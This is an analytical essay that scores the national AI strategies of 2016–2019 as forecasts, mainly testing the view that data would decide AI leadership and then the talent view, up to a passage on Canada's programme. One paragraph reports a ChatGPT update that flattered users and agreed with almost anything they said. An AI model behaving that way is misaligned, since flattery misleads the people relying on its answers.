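# How well the national AI strategies of 2016–2019 predicted the structure of the AI industry

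## The strategies of 2016–2019 and how to score them as forecasts

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for AI research, industry and use. Canada launched the first in March 2017. In *Building an AI World*, a survey for the Canadian research charity CIFAR, Dutton (2018) counted 18 by November 2018 and remarked that governments had never before published plans for the same technology at almost the same time. In the second edition, Kung (2020) counted 28 by January 2020, with another 18 in preparation. By then, the world's fifteen largest economies all had a strategy or had begun work on one.

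These plans relied on expectations about which firms would dominate the future AI industry, which input would be scarce, how much computing the industry would need and which countries would lead. Some officials wrote their expectations down, but many took them for granted and still spent money based on them. France committed €1.5 billion over five years, Germany planned to spend €3 billion by 2025, and South Korea announced 2.2 trillion won, or about $1.9 billion. When Kung surveyed the field in 2020, it was still unclear whether such plans had changed hiring, research output or economic activity.

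Seven to ten years on, we can compare what the strategies expected with the industry that developed. The comparison is useful because governments are still writing AI strategies. More than 60 countries had one by 2025, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), and CIFAR, which leads the Canadian programme, issued a statement on Canada's national AI strategy in June 2026.

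### What AI was at the time

When officials wrote the early plans, "AI" meant many separate systems. One recognised faces, another transcribed speech, and another flagged fraudulent payments. Engineers could reuse little of one system when building the next. The White House's National Science and Technology Council, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), called this "narrow AI" and described it as a set of distinct problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods.

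The Council illustrated how such a system is built with a company that wants to detect fraudulent login attempts. The company collects past attempts and labels each one, with hindsight, as fraudulent or honest. Engineers set some of these examples aside as a test set and use the rest as a training set. They choose a model, which is a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers called parameters, which the Council compared to knobs on a box. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the rule's answers fit the labels as well as possible without making the rule needlessly complicated. Models of the time often had hundreds of millions of parameters, so no procedure could try every setting, and good ones had to search cleverly. Finally, the engineers run the model on the test set to check whether it also works on cases outside its training data.

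The method worked very well within its limits. The best system's error rate in a popular image-recognition contest fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people on the same measure. But each new task needed its own labelled examples, and a model trained on logins was useless for photographs. It was therefore natural to think that AI developers would depend on the organisations that held the data, such as banks with payment records or hospitals with scans.

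Foundation models became commercially important only after 2020. A developer trains one very large model on broad data, mostly text and computer code, to predict the next piece of each passage, which requires no hand-made labels. The same model can then translate, answer questions, write software or flag suspicious logins, often from a written instruction alone. One company pays a great deal to build the model once, and thousands of others use it for tasks that would previously have each needed a separate system.

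Running a finished model for users is called inference. Training takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications in one long run. Inference takes far fewer for each answer, but the total grows with the number of users. The industry calls this amount of calculation computing power, or compute, and uses the same words for the machines that supply it. Most of those machines contain AI accelerators, chips that perform thousands of simple multiplications at once where an ordinary processor performs a few. The best known are graphics processors (GPUs), first designed to draw images for video games, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), designed for AI. An engineer in 2017 could train a login-fraud model on one such chip or without one, while the developer of a leading foundation model now needs large data centres full of them.

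### The documents

The number of strategies depends on the definition used. Dutton required a coordinated set of AI-specific policies, and so left out the United States, where the federal government funded a great deal of research without an overall plan. Kung included the United States after the executive order of February 2019. HolonIQ's *50 National AI Strategies* (2020), a market-research list, uses an even looser definition and includes South Africa, although the country's entry begins with the statement that it has no specific AI strategy.

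It makes sense to include the official reviews that governments commissioned before writing their plans, since they contain much of the reasoning. The UK government (2017) published one such review on 15 October 2017, by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech. Dutton found that many of its 18 recommendations went into the government's strategy six months later. France's strategy drew largely on a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. The European Commission urged every member state to write a strategy, and Van Roy (2020) found in *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* that 16 had done so by February 2020, with the United Kingdom still included.

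The table lists the main documents by date, along with the consultancy reports that supplied many of the economic figures in circulation. The sums are those governments announced at publication.

| Date | Publisher | Document | Aim or claim | Money announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Accenture | *Why Artificial Intelligence Is the Future of Growth* | AI will raise economic growth | – |
| October 2016 | United States | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with a companion research plan | Survey of AI and advice to federal agencies | None |
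| March 2017 | Canada | Pan-Canadian AI Strategy | A higher international profile in AI research and training | C$125 million |
| March 2017 | Japan | Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy | Industrial use of AI in priority sectors | None |
| June 2017 | PwC | *Sizing the Prize* | $15.7 trillion added to the world economy in 2030 | – |
| June 2017 | McKinsey | *Artificial Intelligence: The Next Digital Frontier?* | Early adopters will pull ahead | – |
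| July 2017 | China | New Generation AI Development Plan | World leadership in AI by 2030 | None |
| October 2017 | United Kingdom | Hall–Pesenti review | Growth of the AI industry, partly through easier access to data | – |
| March 2018 | France | Villani report and national strategy | Research institutes, open data, support for start-ups and national champions | €1.5 billion |
| April 2018 | United Kingdom | AI Sector Deal | A global centre for AI | £950 million |
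| April and December 2018 | European Union | *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, then the Coordinated Plan | World leadership in ethical and secure AI | At least €1 billion a year for research |
| May 2018 | South Korea | AI R&D Strategy | To catch up with the United States and China by 2022 | 2.2 trillion won |
| June 2018 | India | National Strategy for AI | Economic growth and social inclusion | None |
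| September 2018 | McKinsey | *Notes from the AI Frontier* | $13 trillion of extra economic activity by 2030 | – |
| November 2018 | Germany | *AI Made in Germany* | Germany and Europe as a leading centre for AI | €3 billion by 2025 |
| February 2019 | United States | Executive Order 13859 | To keep the American lead | None |
| June 2019 | Japan | AI Strategy 2019 | More people with AI skills, wider industrial use | – |
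| December 2019 | South Korea | National Strategy for AI | AI across the whole economy and government | – |

The money column is a poor guide to national effort. The British figure includes contributions from universities and companies. The German figure is what the government intended to spend, and the 2019 budget included only €500 million. China's government gave no figure in its July 2017 plan but still acted on it, later announcing a $2 billion AI park in Beijing for up to 400 companies. However, Kung found that most of the strategies published between November 2018 and January 2020 provided no new money, or provided it for only a few measures.

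The list includes the consultancies because officials and analysts borrowed from them. Dutton opened with McKinsey's $13 trillion estimate to explain why AI merited so much attention. The Council had gone further in 2016, writing that narrow AI had already contributed to the nation's economic vitality. It cited only Accenture's paper, which is about future growth.

### Rules for scoring

A fair test has to consider what kind of statement each sentence makes, because these plans were not written as forecasts. A forecast describes what will happen, a target describes what a government wants to happen, and an assumption is something a plan relies on without stating it. A single document can contain all of these. In his February executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), President Trump declared that the United States "is the world leader" in AI research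 and deployment, which is a claim about the present. The order then made it federal policy to keep that lead, which is a target. It also told agencies to open more of their data to outside researchers, on the assumption that better access to data would help.

A missed target is weak evidence of poor foresight, because the government may have been unlucky or may not have tried hard. The assumption behind the target is easier to judge. For example, South Korea's 2018 plan to train 5,000 AI specialists by 2022 makes sense only if a shortage of specialists was holding the country back, and we can check that whether or not the 5,000 graduated.

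Each statement then needs a due date and an outcome that an outsider can observe, such as a firm's revenue, the number of accelerators in a country, or the country's number of notable models (those that the research group Epoch AI lists as significant). If the strategy gives no date, the due date is December 2026, by which time most of the funded programmes had ended. Hedged forecasts are scored as if they were flat ones. This is slightly unfair to careful writers, since something "very unlikely" should still happen occasionally, but otherwise any hedge could excuse a wrong forecast.

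| Mark | When a statement earns it |
|---|---|
| Right | The outcome came about by the due date, for the reason the writers gave or implied |
| Right for the wrong reason | The outcome came about, but something else caused it |
| Wrong | The date passed without the outcome, or events ruled it out sooner |
| Not yet due | The date lies after December 2026 and the matter is still open |

"Right for the wrong reason" needs its own mark because governments base policy on the reasons behind a forecast. Suppose a ministry expects a few large firms to dominate because they own the most data, so it spends its budget on opening up public data sets. If those firms come to dominate because of something else they own, the forecast is correct but the ministry has spent its money on the wrong thing.

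One sentence from the Council's report of October 2016 shows how the rules work. In the covering letter, the White House's science and technology chiefs wrote that machines were very unlikely to show broad intelligence equal to a human's within 20 years, though they would surpass people at "more and more tasks". The part about broad intelligence is a forecast, due in October 2036. The report describes the outcome to look for as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The forecast is marked *not yet due*, because it can't be confirmed until the deadline, although such a system would prove it wrong sooner. The part about "more and more tasks" has no number or date, and hardly any course of events could have proved it wrong, so it gets no mark.

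The reasoning behind the forecast has fared worse than the forecast. The Council thought general AI was far off because efforts to extend narrow systems had made little headway and each application seemed to need its own methods. Foundation models have since removed that particular obstacle, so the forecast can at best be scored as *right for the wrong reason*. The report also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers asked put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more, which is hard to reconcile with the Council's view that general AI was "very unlikely" by 2036.

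### The forecast to beat

Scoring the strategies as forecasts requires a baseline. Weather forecasters check their work against the naive forecast that tomorrow will be like today, and the equivalent here is that AI would stay as it was in 2018. The ranking of countries is clear from the strategies. President Trump claimed the lead for the United States, the Chinese government hoped to reach first place by 2030, and South Korea wanted to catch up with both. The leading companies were big internet and software groups, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook in the United States and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China. For the technology, the naive forecast is that AI would remain a collection of narrow systems and that the same things would stay scarce.

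The naive forecast takes no effort to make. A strategy that made the same prediction can still be right, but a strategy shows foresight only if it correctly predicted a change or gave a sound reason to expect none. The comparison slightly favours the naive forecast, because it draws on a year or two of events that happened after the 2016 and 2017 strategies were written.

A coin flip is harder to beat than it looks. The Council acknowledged this in a footnote, citing a large review of fifty years of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also noted that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, which took forty years. The strategies of 2016–2019 are now between seven and ten years old, so most of their predictions fall just inside the range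 where forecasters have had some success.

### Four views of what would decide the outcome

The Council attributed the AI boom to plentiful data, better learning methods and more powerful computers, which reinforced one another from about 2010. The strategies differed over which of these, if any, would determine who came out ahead, and most of their predictions and assumptions reflect four views.

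- **Data.** The firms and countries with the most data, and the best access to it, would build the best systems.
- **Research talent.** Able researchers were the scarce input, and the places that trained and kept them would lead.
- **Adoption.** Most of the gains would go to the existing industries and countries that put AI to use fastest, whoever had invented it.
- **Computing power.** Success would depend on access to very large numbers of advanced chips and the money to run them.

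Governments gave some of these views more weight than others. Kung graded all 28 strategies on how specific their measures were in eight policy areas. The most specific measures were in data and digital infrastructure, talent, and industrial policy, which mostly meant helping companies adopt AI. Computing power was not one of the eight areas. Kung's definition of data and digital infrastructure covered open data sets, data partnerships and places to test products, while plans for chips, such as South Korea's in 2018, appear under industrial policy.

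## The view that data would decide who wins

Some governments saw data as a national asset. In its AI plan of July 2017, China's State Council said the country's "unique advantage" combined technological capability, "massive data resources", huge demand for applications and an open market (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed. Data was therefore one of the few inputs in which Chinese planners thought they already had an edge.

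### The case for data

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist there, made the best-known version of the argument in his book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018. He thought AI had produced one real breakthrough in sixty years, deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of adjustable numbers. By 2018 the method was about a decade old and widely understood. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summarises Lee's conclusion that AI had moved from an "Age of Discovery" to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers with a great deal of data would do better than geniuses without it.

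According to the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review AI superpowers* (2020), Lee counted computing power and engineering talent as pillars of AI alongside data, but expected data to become more important as companies turned to applications. He told an audience at Stanford Engineering that most applications needed only young engineers, and that China had plenty of them.

Lee also thought China had more data. In December 2017, he and Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that Chinese people paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans and used shared bicycles 300 times as much, and each payment and ride left a record. Axios' *New paper* (2017) quotes their conclusion that other countries would find this advantage "insurmountable". In a lecture published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee estimated that a Chinese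 company would have three to four times as many users as an American one and would know three to four times as much about each, so it would collect about ten times as much data. He thought the extra data would do more to improve a system than hiring "three brilliant scientists".

The argument relies on a feedback loop in products that learn from use, such as search engines. Each click shows which result was useful, and the company adds it to the training data. The next version gives better results and attracts more users, whose clicks improve the version after that. In *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2019), Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, describes how Google once started such a loop on purpose. Google had no speech data, so it offered a telephone directory that people could talk to, and it learned from whether callers rang the number it suggested.

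A newcomer struggles to enter the loop because it needs customers to get data and data to get customers. Several witnesses described this problem to the House of Lords committee on AI, which published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. The committee called the loop a "data network effect" and warned of "data moats" around Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. It asked the government and the competition authority to review whether these companies were monopolising data. Some witnesses disagreed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that a customer who gives personal data to one company can give the same data to another. The Confederation of British Industry said that raw data was worth nothing and that the value came from expertise in processing it.

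Hall and Pesenti had reached a similar conclusion six months before the committee. The UK government's list of their recommendations begins with a programme to develop data trusts, through which organisations would share data with AI developers on agreed terms. The next two also concern access to data, and the proposals on skills come after them. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019) likewise made data one of the six categories in its scorecard for comparing countries.

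The loop gives a company a lasting lead only if additional data keeps improving the product enough for users to notice, and if rivals cannot get other data that works as well. Economists at the time doubted that either condition held.

### What economists doubted at the time

Varian disputed the first condition, arguing that data has decreasing returns like any other input. His example was a set of 20,580 photographs of 120 dog breeds. A program trained on more of the photographs names the breed more accurately, but each additional batch helps less than the one before.

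A simple rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the error rate is proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples:

error = c / √n

Here n is the number of training examples, and c reflects the quality of the method, with lower values for better methods. A company needs four times as much data to halve its errors. The table shows the mistakes per 10,000 cases when c is 10, for one company and for a rival with the tenfold data advantage that Lee claimed for China.

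| Examples the smaller company has | Its mistakes per 10,000 cases | Mistakes by a rival with ten times the data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 684 |
| 1 million | 100 | 32 | 68 |
| 100 million | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The rival makes about 68 percent fewer mistakes in every row. In the first row, its product works, while the smaller company's hardly does. In the last row, most users could not tell the two products apart. The advantage therefore matters most where every company has little data, or where a single mistake can do serious harm, as in a self-driving car.

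Lee and Triolo claim that a very good scientist with plenty of data will do better than a "super scientist" with little. Under the same square-root rule, ten times the data cuts errors by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so to do better, the super scientist needs a method that cuts errors to less than a third. Methods improved by more than that in the image-recognition contest, where the best error rate fell more than sevenfold between 2011 and 2015 while, as Varian noted, the number of training images stayed fixed. Under the rule, a company relying on data alone would have needed about 55 times as many images to achieve the same improvement. The rule is only an illustration, but it suggests that a few years of better algorithms and hardware could outweigh the whole data advantage that Lee attributed to China.

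Varian also disputed the second condition. He listed nine ways to get data, including buying it, paying people to label it, generating it by computer and using Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that then covered eight years. In his experience, companies were more often short of people who could analyse data than of data itself. His employer had an interest in playing down data monopolies, but the contest results don't depend on his word.

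In *Review of AI Superpowers*, Preston McAfee, a former chief economist of Microsoft, argued that Lee's argument holds best where data goes out of date quickly. In web search, people constantly look for new things, such as a song released this morning, so the company with more queries finds the answer first. A labelled photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge from fifty years ago is nearly as useful for training as a new one, while data about the news loses half its value in less than a day. Under the square-root rule, companies that depend on fresh data stay in the first row of the table because their old examples go out of date. McAfee also doubted that China had much of an advantage. Visa handled about as many transactions as WeChat Pay, and if the Chinese market was as peculiar as Lee said, its data would be almost useless elsewhere.

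In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, compared China and the United States on the quantity, depth, quality, diversity and accessibility of their data, with mixed results. China led in depth, because phones recorded so much of daily life, and in access to data from public spaces. The United States led in quality and diversity. Even on quantity China's advantage was doubtful, since WeChat had 1.1 billion users, nearly all in China, and Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide. Sheehan's closing caveat, which turned out to be important, was that if AI came to need much less user-generated data, data would lose value and advanced chips and research talent would gain it.

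### Where the data view held

Facial recognition in China best supports Lee's view. The task is narrow, accuracy improves with more faces, and the police held the largest collections of faces and could choose which companies received them. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares the software that facial-recognition firms released before and after winning police contracts. It uses each police agency's capacity to record surveillance video to estimate how much data a contract was likely to provide.

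Firms that won contracts rich in data went on to release significantly more commercial software than firms whose contracts provided little. A firm could reuse the face data, and the algorithms it had trained on it, in products for shops and offices. Any police contract also brings money and prestige, which could help a firm by themselves, but comparing contract winners with each other removes much of that effect. *AI-tocracy* (2023), a companion study by the same economists and Andrew Kao, found that firms released about 49 percent more software products in the two years after a contract than before it. That increase reflects everything a contract brings, so the part due to data alone is smaller.

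The web search market supports McAfee's version of the argument. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this user data helped it stay ahead in quality. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. He probably would not have ordered this if rivals could easily have obtained equivalent data elsewhere.

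In both markets, fresh or private data directly improves a specific product. In 2018, most people expected AI to remain a set of such products.

### Where it failed

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that showed in 2020 how much a single system could do with written instructions, largely on web pages that anyone could have downloaded. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that about 60 percent of the training text came from Common Crawl, the archive on Varian's list, and 22 percent from web pages linked by users of the forum Reddit. Books and Wikipedia made up most of the rest. None of it came from customers, since OpenAI had hardly any. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and did not release its first consumer hit, ChatGPT, until November 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and both companies became leading developers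 without a search engine, a social network or an online shop to supply data.

Meta, Facebook's owner, had by far the larger stock of personal data. Yet when it released its Llama 3 models in 2024, it said it had trained them on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources, with no data from its users. In China, too, a company without a consumer business became one of the leaders. DeepSeek started in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund, and its models soon rivalled those of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which had the payment records, searches and messages that Lee was counting on.

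Foundation models need text that covers the whole range of human knowledge, and records of bicycle rides contain very little of that knowledge. China did lead in the depth of its data about each user, which turned out to be an advantage in advertising and recommendations. The English-language web was more useful for foundation models because of its breadth, and anyone could copy it.

The quantity of data still mattered. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a large model's prediction error fell by only about a fifth when they gave it ten times as much text, much less than the square-root rule implies. But small gains in prediction brought large gains in what models could do. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers had been using too little text. With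 the same amount of computing, their model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat one with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Data was as necessary as Lee had thought, but it didn't decide who won because no company could keep the important part of it from the others.

Lee's forecast failed because of an assumption that he had stated openly. In his lecture for the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he was assuming that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, that this "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if such a breakthrough came. Google researchers had already published one in June 2017, more than a year before his book came out, when they described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Few people saw its importance then, so it would be unfair to blame Lee for missing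 it. But a strategy that assumed there would be no breakthroughs relied on something that neither he nor any government could control.

In 2023 Lee founded 01.AI to build foundation models. The company's technical report on its Yi models attributed their performance mainly to the quality of the training data, which engineers had obtained by filtering a large collection of Chinese and English text. This claim about data differed from the 2018 one because it emphasized skill in selecting text, and other companies could hire people with that skill.

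### What became of the data trusts

The British government adopted Hall and Pesenti's proposal, although it wasn't clear what a data trust would be. Their review described it as a set of relationships within a repeatable framework, not a legal entity. The House of Lords committee noticed that many of its witnesses understood the term differently, and that people whose data went into a trust would have no say in its decisions.

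The government asked the Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, to test the idea. In early 2019 the institute ran three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and parking and energy data in the borough of Greenwich. It defined a data trust as a legal structure that gives someone independent responsibility for looking after data, nearly the opposite of what the review had said. Its lawyers concluded that English trust law did not suit data trusts. The institute also commissioned the consultancy London Economics to assess the economic case, which rested on the expectation that easier access to data would make AI research cheaper.

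After that, data trusts became one option among several. In January 2021 the AI Council, the government's advisory body, recommended that Britain improve access to data through "data trusts, cooperatives and contracts", according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *The AI Council calls for a national AI strategy*. Researchers at Cambridge later supported a few small trusts, including one for patients' records from family doctors. Some of these projects may help people control their own data. Hall and Pesenti wanted data trusts to supply training data to AI companies, but none has become an important supplier.

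One reason is that British AI companies lacked other things more than data. According to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*, the country ranked joint first in the world in 2017 for publishing and using open government data. If official data had been the scarce input, Britain would have started with a lead. Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, told the House of Lords committee of an "abundance of labelled data" and named a lack of processing power as one of its main difficulties in developing AI. The committee mentioned this in passing, in a chapter about access to data.

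British governments have nevertheless kept the policy in other forms. Ministers have promised a National Data Library, and in February 2026 a government whip, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, described public data as "a strategic national asset". In the same answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she said that the government had carried out six of the seven data recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Such data has good uses, particularly in medicine, where hospital scans, like police images of faces, are private, specific and hard to replace. But it would be a mistake to expect a data library to produce a frontier lab, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time.

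### Whether data matters again

Defenders of the data view can reasonably reply that developers could ignore private data only while the web still had plenty of unused text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Llama 3, four years later, on fifty times as many. *Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, roughly twenty times Llama 3's training set. The 2024 version predicted that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The 2022 version had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. The date moved partly because developers had learned to use lower-quality pages and to train on the same text several times.

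Website owners are also closing access. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that within a year, the owners of more than a quarter of the most important and actively maintained sources in one widely used web collection had barred AI developers from using them, mostly through instructions to web crawlers. Developers can ignore these instructions at some legal risk. If the restrictions hold, companies that copied the pages earlier will have an advantage over latecomers.

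Developers have responded by paying for data. Reddit disclosed in February 2024 that it had signed licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, and Google and OpenAI both became customers. Matthew Sinclair, who represents technology companies at a trade association, told a UK parliamentary committee that AI companies were buying distinctive data sets that are not publicly available, since they could not strike a deal with every web page. His members would prefer not to pay for public pages, but the pattern of deals broadly fits his description. In September 2025 Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had lawfully bought was fair use, and Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of them.

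These are large sums, but they weaken the argument that data protects its owner from competitors. Reddit sold the same posts to two competitors, and any company can buy a printed book. Licensing costs keep out small developers, as do the costs of chips and staff, but they don't give one rich company an advantage over another.

The market for expert-written data works in much the same way. Developers now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult questions, model answers and marking schemes. Mercor, which recruits these experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling companies, to get closer to this supply. The stake did not give Meta exclusive access, because OpenAI and Google soon moved their work to other suppliers.

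Developers can also generate synthetic data by computer. The early worry was "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose touch with real data. The Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, reviewed the research in 2025 and reported that models deteriorated when developers replaced real data with synthetic data, but not when they added synthetic data to the real data. Adding it didn't necessarily improve the results, however. Synthetic text is therefore an uncertain substitute for text from the web in the first stage of training.

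Training a model on examples it generates itself works better in later stages, when a computer can check the answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model to reason. The model tried to solve problems in mathematics and programming, a program checked the results, and the training procedure reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. The Go program that Sheehan mentioned in 2019 had learned in a similar way, by playing against itself. People still have to write good problems and reliable checks, and each attempt uses computing power. In a June 2025 House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, a member who reviewed the evidence noted both a lack of training data and the view that "more is not always more". These points are consistent if developers lack a particular kind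 of data.

User interactions are the best candidate for a loop like the one Lee described. The company behind Cursor, a program for writing code, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its suggestion model several times a day on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. The company could learn from more than 400 million requests a day, data that a newcomer couldn't buy. Anthropic evidently valued such data too, since in August 2025 it began asking consumers to let it train on their conversations.

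General chatbots have benefited less clearly from user data. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so adding this data made the model worse. OpenAI has had the most users of any chatbot developer for most of the time since 2022, yet companies with far fewer users have matched its models. If conversations were as useful to a chatbot as clicks are to a search engine, OpenAI's lead should have grown.

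### Verdict

The forecast that the firms with the most data would build the best AI is *wrong* for foundation models, which became the centre of the industry. It is *right* for facial recognition in China and for web search, though the naive forecast does as well in search, where Google was already far ahead in 2018. Lee and Triolo's view that consumer data gave China an "insurmountable" advantage is also *wrong*, because the leading Chinese developers have competed with models trained on much the same kind of text as everyone else's. Lee thought China could be ahead in business AI in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, but how close China has come remains an open question.

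The House of Lords committee correctly warned that power would collect in a few, mostly American, companies, but it wrongly attributed this to their stocks of personal data. The proposal for data trusts rested on the mistaken assumption that better access to other organisations' data would remove the main obstacle for British AI companies. Computing capacity proved scarcer than data. Hall and Pesenti made one recommendation about it, the twelfth of eighteen, which was that research bodies should coordinate their demand for computing capacity and negotiate for it together.

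## The view that research talent would decide who wins

Kai-Fu Lee's forecast went wrong partly because eight researchers at Google published the transformer. One of them, Aidan Gomez, was still an undergraduate at the University of Toronto. This is strong evidence for the view that a few exceptional researchers would decide who won, and many governments held some version of that view. In the first CIFAR survey, Dutton found that scientific research was among the top three priorities in 16 of the 18 strategies, compared with 13 for industrial use of AI.

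### The case for talent

Deep learning came out of a handful of university groups. From 2004 CIFAR funded a small network of researchers led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York University, when most of the field had given up on neural networks. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. The three formed a company with no product and auctioned it to Google for $44 million. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to run its new laboratory. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London research company with no product for sale, for a reported £400 million.

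High salaries also suggested a shortage of researchers. *The New York Times* reported in October 2017 that AI specialists, including some who had just finished a doctorate, were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. DeepMind spent $138 million on its roughly 400 employees in 2016, about $345,000 each.

Companies also opened laboratories where the professors lived. Google opened them in Montreal and Toronto, Facebook in Paris and Montreal, and DeepMind chose Edmonton for its first office outside Britain because Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, taught there. A government could therefore hope that if it paid for a professor, the professor would attract students, companies would open offices to hire them, and some of the students would start companies of their own. This approach also suited governments because they already knew how to fund universities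 but didn't know how to create a company like Google.

This view had two obvious weak points. Companies could hire researchers away from universities, as Uber did in 2015 when it recruited about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers also published nearly everything, so one country could fund an idea that others put to use. Castro and colleagues noted in 2019 that Chinese researchers quickly reproduced foreign algorithms from papers freely available online.

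### What governments paid for

Canada spent C$125 million over five years on three institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto) and on a CIFAR programme of research chairs to attract and keep professors.

In Britain, Hall and Pesenti asked for 200 more doctoral places, an industry-funded Masters programme with a first cohort of 300, and a national institute for AI. The government gave the last role to the Alan Turing Institute, which five universities had set up in 2015 for data science. According to Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* (2019), the government's doctoral training centres would take 1,000 students over five years, with £100 million from the state, £78 million from companies and £23 million from universities. IT Pro's *UK universities receive £110m to fund AI Masters and PhD courses* reported up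 to 200 places on the Masters programme, fewer than the review had wanted.

France created four institutes, and Germany promised at least 100 additional AI professorships, a target its research ministry later reported passing. Unlike the other countries, Germany has also funded its university AI centres permanently, through its federal and state governments, since 2022. The French institutes started with four years of funding.

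The British centres admitted their first doctoral students in autumn 2019, so most of that cohort finished in 2023 or later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The French institutes were not fully operating until 2021. Even if the programmes had worked perfectly, they came too late to have much influence on which companies took the lead in foundation models.

### What the head counts already showed

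By 2019 there was enough data for a rough test of the talent view. Castro and colleagues compared the European Union, which then included Britain, with the United States and China.

| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with an AI paper or patent, 2007–2017 | 43,064 | 28,536 | 18,232 |
| Of these, in the world's top 10 percent by citations and output | 5,787 | 5,158 | 977 |
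| Authors at 21 leading AI conferences, 2018 | 4,840 | 10,295 | 2,525 |
| Share of those authors with a doctorate from there | 21% | 44% | 11% |
| Foreign academics who joined its industry, 1998–2017 | 834 | 1,283 | 58 |

The first two rows favour Europe. The first row counts anyone who published at least one paper in ten years, so it includes many people who could not have built a competitive system. The conference figures are a closer measure of the talent companies were paying for, and they show more than twice as many people in the United States as in Europe.

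Europe also had too few researchers in leading companies, and too little start-up funding, for its research talent to give it the lead. Of the 20 companies with the most AI researchers, ten were American, with 1,623 researchers in total, and six were European, with 522. European AI start-ups raised less venture capital and private equity from 2016 to 2018 than either American or Chinese start-ups raised in 2017 alone.

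China had fewer highly ranked researchers than Italy, which had 987. If talent had been decisive, China should have been a distant third behind the United States and Europe. Castro and colleagues gave talent 15 of the 100 points in their scorecard and put China second overall, well ahead of Europe, because of its funding, adoption and data.

### Canada

Canada got much of the research it paid for. The second phase of its strategy provides C$443.8 million from 2021 to 2031, and the federal industry ministry, ISED, reviewed it in *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). The programme had 129 research chairs in 2023–24, who supervised 310 graduates that year, nearly twice the target of 160. In 2024 Canada ranked second in the world in AI papers published per person.

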